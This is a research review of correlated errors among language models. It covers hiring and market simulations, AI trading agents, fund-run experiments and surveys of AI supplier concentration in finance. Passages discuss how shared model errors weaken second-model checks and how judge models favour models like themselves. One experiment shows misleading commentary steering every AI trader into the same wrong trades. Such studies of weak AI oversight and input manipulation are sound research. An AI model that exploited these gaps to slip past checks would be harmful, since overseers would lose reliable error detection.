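The third dataset is closer to an operational decision. Twenty models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers scored 450 of the pairings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model score and human score correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the method, since both gaps subtract the same human score, so an unusual human score shifts both in the same direction.

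Kim and colleagues used these scores to simulate a hiring market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms judged independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model chosen at random from the twenty, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would pick the same top quarter. In this simulation, using different models prevented most of the extra exclusion caused by sharing one, but still left far more applicants without an interview than independent judgments would. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

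The simulation's results are more mixed when each firm has a single vacancy to fill. Among the markets that used language models, the one with a single shared model was the worst at hiring the applicants whom the human raters scored highest, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests. The market in which firms used the latest model from each of several companies was the best. Those models' errors correlate more than those of models picked at random, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. The shared model did benefit applicants who were hired, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose a firm they liked. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job under the shared model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

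### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result on accuracy with a finer measure, which they call chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model gives each option a probability, such as 51 percent for one answer and 49 percent for another. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

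Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on ten-option questions would, by chance, both be right on 81 percent of questions and share a wrong answer on another 0.1 percent. If their observed agreement is 87 percent, κ is (0.87 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811), or about 0.31. Most of the raw agreement comes from the models' accuracy, so 87 percent doesn't mean they are nearly identical.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. κ was higher among more accurate models on both question sets. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind operators buy.

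Two models can have more closely correlated errors and still be wrong together less often, because better models make fewer errors. Suppose two older models each err on 30 percent of cases with an error correlation of 0.3, while two newer ones each err on 5 percent with a correlation of 0.6. The older pair are both wrong on about 15 percent of cases and the newer pair on about 3 percent. But the second model is a less useful check in the newer pair, because it is also wrong on 62 percent of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 51 percent in the older pair.

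### Hard questions or shared training

Models may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data or because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalyzed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They counted two models as unusually alike only if the models agreed more than those estimates predicted. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some of it remained, and the models clustered by developer rather than by whether they were better at mathematics or reading.

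The method can't detect a weakness that every model in the sample shares, so this result may be less damaging to the earlier findings than it looks. It estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same gap in their training, it treats the questions in that gap as hard and doesn't count the shared errors as correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These seemed unrelated to one another, and the correlation came back as models from other developers were added. They conclude that the Helm data can't show which explanation is right.

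The reason models fail together doesn't change the size of the joint failure, and Knight and Leveson wrote that, from an operational viewpoint, it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input. But the reason does affect the choice of remedy. If a kind of referral letter is hard for any model, adding a second model won't help, but a model with different training might help if the cause is a gap in shared data.

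An earlier study, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), varied the components that systems share to test whether systems with common components fail the same individuals. Its measure is the proportion of people whom every system fails, divided by the proportion expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10 percent of people, both would fail 1 percent if their failures were independent, so an actual figure of 3 percent gives a score of 3.

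An experiment on shared data used simple models trained on German credit records and US census records. The models for different tasks, such as predicting a person's employment and health insurance, learned either from the same individuals or from different individuals drawn from the same population. Sharing the individuals generally raised the score, although not in every run. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, so checking each model's accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

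The results for shared base models were mixed. In Bommasani and colleagues' image tests, models built on a common foundation model, CLIP, failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had all picked up the quirks of one small collection of celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training helped to avoid. In the language tests, they compared ways of adapting one base model, RoBERTa. Failures overlapped most when the base stayed frozen and only a final layer was trained. They overlapped less, and by similar amounts, when fine-tuning adjusted the whole model and when training changed less than 0.1 percent of its parameters. So the proportion of a model that two operators have in common is a poor guide to how many failures they will share. CLIP and RoBERTa are far smaller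 than the models that banks and hospitals now use, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for those.

### Forecasting errors and the people who see them

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro measured error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are close to being a single forecaster.

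The correlation of 0.77 can't support that conclusion. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for both models, their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. Two programs that each produced an unrelated random number between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half of the events happened. The three models forecast far better than random numbers, but a correlation of 0.77 is still weak evidence of whether they share weaknesses or made similar errors because the same events were hard to predict. Spiro contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, and a fair comparison would need human errors on the same questions. Better evidence of shared mistakes is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

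Spiro also tested whether such errors pass into human judgement. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and checked whether the crowd's forecasts then moved towards the models' answers. The forecasts did move slightly that way, but they were also moving towards the truth, and once he allowed for that, no clear influence remained. The test was weak, with only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. He also generated the models' forecasts in 2025, whereas the "after" forecasts date from early 2023, when people could only have consulted earlier models. Metaculus forecasters are also skilled, with an average squared error about half that of the best of the three models, so a tired clinician approving drafts may behave quite differently.

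Spiro also compared the models' biases with the crowd's. Before ChatGPT existed, the crowd already overestimated technology questions by 25 points, the same as the models' average error, and its biases across five topics resembled theirs. Spiro infers that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a human reviewer is least likely to catch the mistakes that people also tend to make. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just five topics and 16 technology questions.

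### Prompts, documents, fine-tuning and staff

All these tests study models on their own, but nobody deploys them that way. Two hospitals that use the same model write different prompts, look up different patient records, and have different staff reading the output, and they may also fine-tune the model on their own notes. Any of these differences could make their mistakes less correlated, but very few experiments measure by how much.

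*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the effect of changing prompts. It tested models on rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models. In six models, differences between runs, which included different versions of the prompt, explained at most 11 percent of the variation in errors. Changing the model made far more difference than changing the prompt, but different models still shared much of their error. At a correlation of 0.59, averaging thirty answers reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. The models were small, and the prompts probably differed less than those of two hospitals would.

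*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It found that a model's output is less varied than its training data and that this is difficult to correct. Kim and colleagues report that changing the prompts and sampling more randomly didn't help. But this work measured variety rather than errors, and a model can phrase the same mistake in many ways.

The RoBERTa results suggest that fine-tuning reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Cohen and colleagues' proofs about shared bases also imply that fine-tuning won't reliably remove a blind spot.

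No one seems to have measured how retrieved documents affect whether models make the same mistakes. Retrieval could make shared mistakes less likely when each hospital gives a model its own patients' records, and more likely when banks all retrieve the same sanctions list or the same regulator's guidance.

The inputs also differ, and this may be the largest difference. A benchmark puts the same question to every model, so its correlations show only how likely two models are to fail together if the same kind of case reaches both operators. None of the tests described here used decisions from a working bank, hospital or utility, though the résumés and the German credit records come closest.

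Many of the tested models are also out of date. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' résumé test were from 2024, as was GPT-4o, one of the three models Spiro tested. The link between accuracy and similarity suggests that today's models are at least as similar to each other, but this is an extrapolation, and developers have changed how they train models since then.

### Is a second model a good backup?

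A second model helps during an outage if it runs on separate infrastructure and the operator can switch to it in time. It doesn't matter in this case whether the two models make the same mistakes, because the second only has to answer while the first can't.

When a model produces wrong output with no sign of failure, the operator doesn't know to switch to a backup. A second model helps only if it runs alongside the first and a person reviews the cases where the two disagree.

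How many errors a second model catches depends on the pair. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better. On one test, leading models from different providers averaged 89 percent accuracy, and their errors correlated at 0.42, about the same as for two Gemini models. From those figures, the second model would repeat about 48 percent of the first one's errors, compared with 11 percent if their errors were independent. The second model is still worth having, since it would expose about half of the first one's errors and send only 11 percent of all cases to a person, but an operator that assumed independence would expect it to expose nearly nine in ten errors.

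A weaker model can be a better check on a leading model than another leading model is. In the same study, the errors of leading models and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. If the open-weight model were wrong 25 percent of the time, it would repeat about a third of the first model's errors, and so catch more of them than the second leading model does. However, the two would disagree on about 29 percent of cases, and most of those disagreements would be false alarms. A fraud team that already has too many alerts might reasonably prefer the second leading model, even though its errors overlap more with the first model's.

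Using a second model to grade the first one's answers, instead of comparing answers the two produce separately, introduces a further bias. Goel and colleagues had models grade written answers without an answer key, and all nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. Part of the explanation, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it shares that answer.

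Adding more models also has limits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested a pool of recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 models in a leading group got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong in one set and the same 6 of 200 in a harder set, about 3 percent of each. No vote among the 15 could have produced the right answers to those questions. Here too, the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer of these shared failures than occurred, even with only one model per provider. The counts are small, however, and a mistake in the answer key would look just like a question that every model gets wrong.

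Results vary so much between pairs of models that a general rule about "different suppliers" isn't much help. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models deviated in almost the same pattern across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. A bank can test its own pair by running both models on a few thousand old cases with known outcomes and counting how many of the first model's errors the second also makes. It should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

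Even a well-chosen pair of models protects one bank better than it protects the banking system. If twenty banks all use the same second model to check the same leading model, each will make fewer mistakes, but all twenty will share the mistakes that the second model misses.

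## Market simulations with AI traders

The tests of shared mistakes asked each model the same questions separately, so no model's answer affected another's. In a market, every order moves the price, and the other traders see the new price. Similar mistakes can then build on one another, or one trader's mistake can give the others a reason to trade against it.

In economics, herding means that traders set aside their private information and follow the crowd. Central banks often cite it as a risk of AI in finance. Herding requires traders to watch one another, but traders can also move together because they read the same news in the same way. AI agents that share training or data can likewise act alike without any contact.

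A simulated market suits this kind of test because the researcher sets the asset's true value and can measure how far the price differs from it. Hospitals have no comparable measure of how well fifty triage tools perform collectively.

### Seven models and 64 scenarios

The most direct test is in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross, Andrew Lo and three colleagues at MIT and Harvard. They first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Part of each answer is correct reasoning about the gap, since a trader should buy an asset worth 120 when its price is 100. They used a regression to remove each model's response to the gap, then measured how closely each pair of models' remaining responses moved together across the scenarios.

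The remainders correlated more strongly in pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks. Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies that the correlation between two models' remainders was typically about 0.5.

The study offers limited evidence for its finding about companies. It lists two models from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs could have had a company in common. The listed models also range from a small Llama model that scores 35 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88 percent. A small model that answers erratically will correlate weakly with every other model, and this alone could produce some of the trend. Still, the trend is in the same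 direction as the results of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues on exam-style questions.

As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, a trader who reacts sensibly to an analyst's warning also adds to the remainder, so not all of it is error. The figure of 0.010 therefore limits how far the models' shared reactions can cancel out, and some of those reactions may be right.

### When every trader reads the same commentary

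The second part of the study simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. Its fair value was 100 at first, 120 from round 33 and 90 from round 66. The AI traders saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the fair value. They traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the balance of buying and selling. In each run, all the AI traders used the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

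With all three models, the price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. In markets with only AI traders, the tracking error (the average distance between price and value) was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Sonnet has the highest benchmark scores of the three but had the largest error, because it traded the least in response to a given mispricing. The traders' similarity did not worsen average pricing here, because their shared belief was correct.

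Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every AI trader read in every round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, prices still tracked value better than with random traders alone. In the other condition, all eight comments claimed that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, a trader who followed this advice would have valued the asset at less than 100 and so sold at a price of 100 instead of buying.

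In markets with only AI traders, the misleading commentary raised the tracking error to between five and seven times its level in markets with only random traders. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68 percent of Gemini's orders, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's did so when the comments were misleading.

This shows that a shared input can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but it is poor evidence about the danger of sharing a model. The agents got trading instructions from the commentary, and any simple program that followed them would have failed in the same way. No run mixed models from different families, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better. It also had no comparison group of human traders reading the same comments. Ross and colleagues' theory predicts that mixing would help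 only a little, because it would dilute the habits that come from one family's training but not the effects of a news feed that every family receives. The simulations were also small, with five runs per condition in the first market and three in the market with commentary.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*. Their Federal Reserve working paper repeats a 2009 experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaces the people with four language models. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70 percent of the time. The trader also sees the earlier trades and decides what to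 do for each colour. A trader is herding if they would trade in the same direction as most others have, whichever colour they receive.

In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders always do best by acting on their own signals. The models did this in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. In another version, the price adjusts too slowly, and following the crowd would have been the most profitable choice in more than a third of decisions. The models acted on their own signals even more often there, in 97 percent of decisions, compared with 51 percent for the professionals.

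The models never herded in either version, and the professionals rarely did. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in 5 or 6 percent of decisions, and the professionals refused to trade more than twice as often as they herded. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the models follow their own information more than people do, but it suggests that AI could reduce herding only slightly.

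The models avoided herding partly by mistake. In one session, most earlier traders had bought, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, ignoring the information in the earlier trades. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought on either signal. All four models missed every profitable chance to herd. The exam-style tests measured this kind of shared error, although here the error happened to keep the market orderly.

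A profit-seeking firm has a reason to correct that error. When given guidance in the prompt on when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revision of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, simulated 1,000 markets of 100 rounds with traders who behaved as the models had in the experiment. With unguided AI traders, the price settled on the true value. The typical market with guided traders reached that value faster, and at least three-quarters of these markets ended within 0.13 of it. But in the worst market the price was off by almost 100, the largest possible error, because a few misleading early signals led traders to herd in the wrong direction.

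Another variation came much closer to a common-mode failure. When Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. If many firms had relied on the older model, they would all have traded the wrong way at the same moment. All four models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and their successors may not share this weakness.

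Other experiments with AI traders have had mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices stayed near the true value in a type of market where people usually produce bubbles and crashes. The agents' portfolios were also more similar than people's, which suggests less variety in their strategies. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), by contrast, found pronounced behavioural biases and an unusually close link between agents' expectations and their trades. A person who expects a crash may still hesitate to sell. If AI traders act on their expectations more readily, a mistaken expectation that they share will affect prices sooner.

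### A run on an investment fund

An investor may have reason to withdraw only because others are withdrawing, as in a bank run. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and other economists from the European Central Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and two universities, tests how AI investors behave in that situation. In the experiment, 30 AI investors held shares in a fund alongside 20 passive investors who never withdrew. Each AI investor could withdraw immediately and receive 1, or stay for a later payment. The fund had to sell assets at a loss to pay those who left, so each withdrawal reduced what remained for everyone else.

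The outcome depends on the strength of the fund's investments, which ranges from 0 to 1 in the model. Below 0.5, every investor should leave, and above 0.77, every investor should stay. In between, an investor should stay if they expect the others to stay and leave if they expect the others to leave, so theory can't predict which will happen. At a strength of 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else leaves, 1 if 20 others leave, and 0.79 if all 29 do.

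Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. Some used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method similar to those already common in algorithmic trading. The others used the language model DeepSeek R1, with a separate request but the same prompt for each investor.

When the fund might default, nearly all the Q-learning investors left, even when the fund was so strong that staying was the better choice on average. Each default they experienced while staying lowered their estimate of the value of staying. They then stayed less often, which gave them fewer chances to learn that the estimate was too low. The language-model investors never left a strong fund, but they split over funds of middling strength because some expected the other investors to stay and some expected the others to leave.

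*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for the ECB by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), described the language-model investors as less prone to runs but also less predictable. It suggested circuit breakers, which pause trading during turmoil, as one safeguard.

The split shows that two firms with the same model and prompt can make different decisions, but this is only limited reassurance. The researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, and the differences arose from tiny numerical variations between requests. Variations that small change the model's decision only when it is almost evenly balanced between two answers. The result also comes from one language model and three rounds of requests.

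### Why the results differ

In the version of Hansen and Lee's experiment where herding could be profitable, three of the four models followed exactly the same rule in every decision, but their trades still differed because each trader received its own signal. Ross and colleagues instead gave every trader the same commentary, and the traders made the same mistake.

Suppose 100 traders each receive an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time. About 70 of them trade in the right direction, and the majority is almost never wrong. If one AI service interprets the news for all of them, they effectively share a single signal, and all 100 are wrong at once 30 percent of the time. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that AI could make traders more alike in this way.

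How reassuring their result is therefore depends on how much private information AI traders would have in practice. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a conference discussion of the study, Liu pointed out that almost everything available to an AI model is public, and asked whether the finance professionals who help train these models might have taught them not to herd. Real firms probably fall between the two experiments. They have their own research and can see their clients' orders, but they also read the same company filings and news.

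The fund simulation also differs in that investors in a fund of middling strength have two defensible choices, so even identical models can disagree. In the trading case, when the fair value is 120 and the price is 100, the right choice is to buy, and similar models will tend to do so.

### Could AI make financial crises faster and fiercer?

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) expect AI to make markets calmer on most days but crises more severe. Crises get worse because AI amplifies weaknesses that the financial system already has, such as heavy borrowing and assets that are hard to sell quickly. In their theoretical model, an institution under stress has to decide whether to run or stay, and running becomes more attractive when others run. AI gives institutions more precise information, draws on the same data at many firms, and acts quickly,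 so institutions are likely to reach the same decision at nearly the same time.

In one version of the fund simulation, Anand and colleagues gave each investor a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength. According to their formula, investors should leave if their estimate is below about 0.57. If estimates can be wrong by up to 0.05, the first investors leave when the true strength falls to 0.62 and the last when it reaches 0.52. If estimates can be wrong by only 0.01, the whole run takes place between 0.58 and 0.56. More precise information leaves the average tipping point unchanged but removes most of the gradual withdrawals that could have warned the fund's managers. The language-model investors followed this pattern closely at both levels of precision.

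There is also evidence against the argument. The ordinary models in Hansen and Lee's study didn't herd, and the language-model investors stayed in strong funds. In the middle range, disagreement among these investors turned potential full runs into partial ones. Fast trading can also speed up recoveries as well as crashes. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms with similar rules erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, but only briefly.

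Much of this counter-evidence concerns how models behave by default, but Hansen and Lee's guided traders herded after a change of prompt and earned more by doing so. Competition could therefore push firms toward what Danielsson and Uthemann fear. Their argument is still theoretical, and no simulation has yet combined language models, heavy borrowing and realistic trading speeds.

AI agents might also copy one another more when conditions get worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows how this could multiply harm. In a simple version of the idea, each agent would fail 2 percent of the time by itself, but its failure rate also rises by half of the group's overall rate, so the group's rate settles at 4 percent. If each agent's rate rises by four-fifths of the group's rate instead, the group's rate settles at 10 percent. No experiment has tested whether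 agents do copy one another more under stress.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the worst risks from a shared model, and that regulators would have to limit dependence on any one model in advance. Their numbers are only illustrative, and their conclusion depends partly on assuming that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption doesn't fit a hospital or bank that requires a person to approve such actions.

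### What could carry over to hospitals and power grids

Nobody seems to have run comparable experiments on hospitals or utilities, so these results apply to them only by analogy. The results that depend on shared errors carry over best because they don't require prices. Suppose 100 electricity suppliers each forecast tomorrow's demand, and each forecast is typically off by 1 megawatt. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 10 megawatts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as the remainders did in Ross and colleagues' panel, the total is typically off by about 70 megawatts, and the grid needs far more power in reserve.

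The effect of misleading commentary doesn't depend on prices either. Hospital tools that all consult the same mistaken drug warning could give the same bad advice, even if they run on different models.

Markets also give people a financial incentive to correct mistakes, an incentive that hospitals lack. When a price is wrong, anyone with better information can profit by trading against the crowd, which pushes the price back. Nobody earns money by correcting a referral letter that fifty hospitals have misread. But hospitals also avoid the feedback that can deepen a market fall, because one hospital's misreading doesn't change the letters that others receive. Wholesale electricity is traded at market prices, so AI agents trading it could reproduce the simulation results more directly.

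Hospital billing is an intermediate case, which Ross and colleagues sketch but don't test. Hospitals' models look for codes that bring higher payments, and insurers' models look for reasons to refuse claims. If the hospitals' models all exploit the same ambiguity in the rules, the insurers' models may learn from the inflated claims to refuse more claims, including valid ones, and the shared behavior on each side would then make the other side's worse.

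Something like a run could also happen in emergency care. When one hospital turns ambulances away, nearby hospitals get busier and have more reason to do the same. If similar models advised all the hospitals using the same regional data, the hospitals might all stop accepting ambulances within minutes of one another, even though each decision would look sensible to the hospital that made it.

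## Surveys of shared suppliers in banks, hospitals and utilities

A researcher can give every trader in a simulated market the same model. Whether real operators are in a similar position depends on how many of them use the same supplier (concentration), what they use it for (criticality) and how fast they could replace it (substitutability). The FSB's 2025 monitoring report proposed indicators for all three.

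To assess criticality, meaning the importance of the work an AI service supports, the FSB suggests that authorities compile registers of critical AI services, much as the EU requires financial firms to list their technology contracts. It also suggests counting the systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI. To assess concentration, it suggests counting the critical AI services that depend on one supplier or on several closely connected ones. To assess substitutability, it suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used services, using mostly public sources such as leaderboards that rank language models.

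No single indicator can identify the most worrying services, which are critical, shared and hard to replace. If every bank in a country used one model to tidy up meeting notes, an outage would do little harm despite the total concentration. The harm would also be small if the banks used the model to screen payments but could each switch to another within minutes. An authority therefore needs all the indicators for the same service, but the surveys of financial firms mostly measure one at a time.

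### Who answered

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth AI survey that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. The share of firms using AI was 86 percent, compared with 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022, but the regulators cautioned that the respondents and scope had changed between surveys. In 2024, 118 firms took part, including 50 UK banks.

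AI systems are also unevenly spread across firms. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43 percent of the total, while almost half of the firms had ten systems or fewer. Any percentage of systems therefore depends heavily on a few firms, and could change noticeably if one or two of them counted their systems differently.

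The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, ran a broader survey. Its report, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers 352 financial firms around the world, 146 AI vendors, and 130 regulators and central banks. More than half of the financial firms were fintechs, younger companies that deliver financial services through technology, and 53 percent of all the financial firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. Unlike the UK figures, which give more weight to the heaviest users, the Cambridge figures count a small payments start-up as much as a large bank.

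### How critical are the bought systems?

Firms in the 2026 UK survey bought 39 percent of their AI systems from outside suppliers, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. They bought 53 percent of the systems they rated high-materiality, up from 35 percent in 2024.

The second figure needs care because high-materiality systems were only about 7 percent of the total in 2026, down from 16 percent in 2024. Out of 1,000 systems, about 70 would be high-materiality, and firms would have bought 37 of those and built 33. About 9.5 percent of bought systems were therefore high-materiality, compared with 5.4 percent of in-house ones. In 2024 both rates were around 16 percent, so the gap is new, unless changes in the sample created it. Wraight notes that the number of high-materiality systems has grown since 2024, so their share must have fallen because firms added minor systems even faster.

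The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) defines materiality as a firm's own rating of a system's impact, based on measures such as the number of customers affected and on the system's importance to the firm's decisions, solvency and financial performance. This also differs slightly from what the FSB means by criticality. A firm can apply the Bank's definition correctly and still miss harm that depends on other firms. For example, a hundred banks might each rate a complaints-sorting tool as low-materiality because staff can sort complaints by hand for a few days, but a flaw in the model they share could hide reports of the same new fraud from all of them.

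The ways firms use AI give some reassurance about sudden failures. In the CCAF survey, four of the five most common uses were in the back office, led by process automation, which 79 percent of firms had at least piloted. But many firms had also at least piloted more consequential uses, including fraud detection (57 percent) and credit risk modelling (54 percent). In the 2024 UK survey, firms rated 71 percent of their foundation-model uses as low-materiality and 12 percent as high, compared with 16 percent rated high for all AI uses. Foundation models made up only 17 percent of AI uses at that time, while gradient boosting, an older technique that combines many small decision trees, made up 32 percent. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56 percent of systems, so the 2024 breakdown is a poor guide to today's mix.

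People also still make most of the final decisions. Among the firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, but DIGIT reports that only 2 percent had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Vendors are further ahead, with 24 percent of those in the CCAF survey offering products that can run without any human involvement. UK firms could therefore move quickly to more autonomous systems if they chose to.

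Keeping a person in charge limits the immediate damage from a wrong output, but does less to limit the damage from an outage. If a fraud team handles 500 alerts a day with an AI assistant but can handle only 200 without it, 300 alerts go unread on a day when the assistant is down, even though a person makes every decision. Survey questions about how much autonomy a system has won't detect this dependence.

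### How concentrated are the suppliers?

In the 2026 UK survey, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported. The closest 2024 figure, 73 percent, covers only cloud suppliers, so the change of category may explain the difference.

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three model suppliers had a 44 percent share, up from 18 percent in 2022. The top three data suppliers had 33 percent, up from 25 percent. Models were still much less concentrated than cloud services, but the gap was narrowing fast. The 44 percent figure dates from before generative AI made up most reported systems.

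These percentages are shares of all supplier mentions, so they don't show how many firms a single failure would affect. Suppose 100 firms each name three model suppliers, and the top three suppliers get 132 of the 300 mentions, or 44 percent. If each of the three is on 44 firms' lists, the failure of any one affects 44 firms. But if one supplier is on all 100 lists and the other two are on 16 each, the share is still 44 percent, and the failure of that one supplier affects every firm.

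CCAF reports the proportion of firms that use each supplier, which is the better measure for common-mode failure. The table shows these figures for the 342 financial firms that answered the question. Firms could name several suppliers.

| Model supplier | All financial firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% |
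| Meta | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft (its own models) | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 19% | 10% |
| No foundation model | 5% | 2% | 9% |

The chance that two of these firms picked at random both use OpenAI is about 58 percent. For two traditional institutions, which are closer to what most people call banks, it is about 41 percent. CCAF warns that the market has probably shifted since the firms answered the survey.

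The same answers look less concentrated on the UK measure, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic receiving 573 of the 943 mentions that went to the twelve listed suppliers, or about 61 percent. In a contribution to the same report, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, put the top five suppliers' share at over 80 percent. The published counts for all respondents, including vendors and regulators, give between 68 and 77 percent, depending on whether the total includes a category for "others". The market is concentrated either way, but the contribution doesn't adequately explain its higher figure.

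Amazon Web Services is the most widely used cloud provider among fintechs, at 57 percent, and Microsoft Azure is the most widely used among traditional institutions, at 43 percent. An Azure failure would therefore affect established banks and insurers more, and an Amazon failure would affect newer companies more. More than a third of traditional institutions also run AI on their own premises or in a local cloud, which would protect those systems from an outage at the big cloud companies.

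The regulators share some of these dependencies. In the CCAF survey, 48 percent of them used OpenAI models, so an outage could slow a supervisor just as the firms it supervises start to call. This is probably a minor problem for now, because about half of the regulators were still exploring AI or not using it.

### Can another supplier take over?

The CCAF figures imply that financial firms that use foundation models have nearly three suppliers on average. Whether the extra suppliers serve as backups depends on how each firm uses them.

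Suppose a bank uses AI to screen payments, answer customers and summarise contracts, and each supplier is down one day in 100, independently of the others. If the bank uses one supplier for everything, it loses all three tasks on one day in 100. If it uses a different supplier for each task and cannot move work between them, it loses at least one task on about three days in 100 but almost never loses all three at once. If any supplier can take over any task, a task stops only when all three suppliers are down, about one day in a million.

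Splitting the tasks among suppliers keeps one outage from stopping all of this bank's work, but it doesn't protect the banking system if other banks split their tasks the same way. If they all buy payment screening from one supplier, an outage at that supplier stops payment screening at every bank, however many other suppliers each has.

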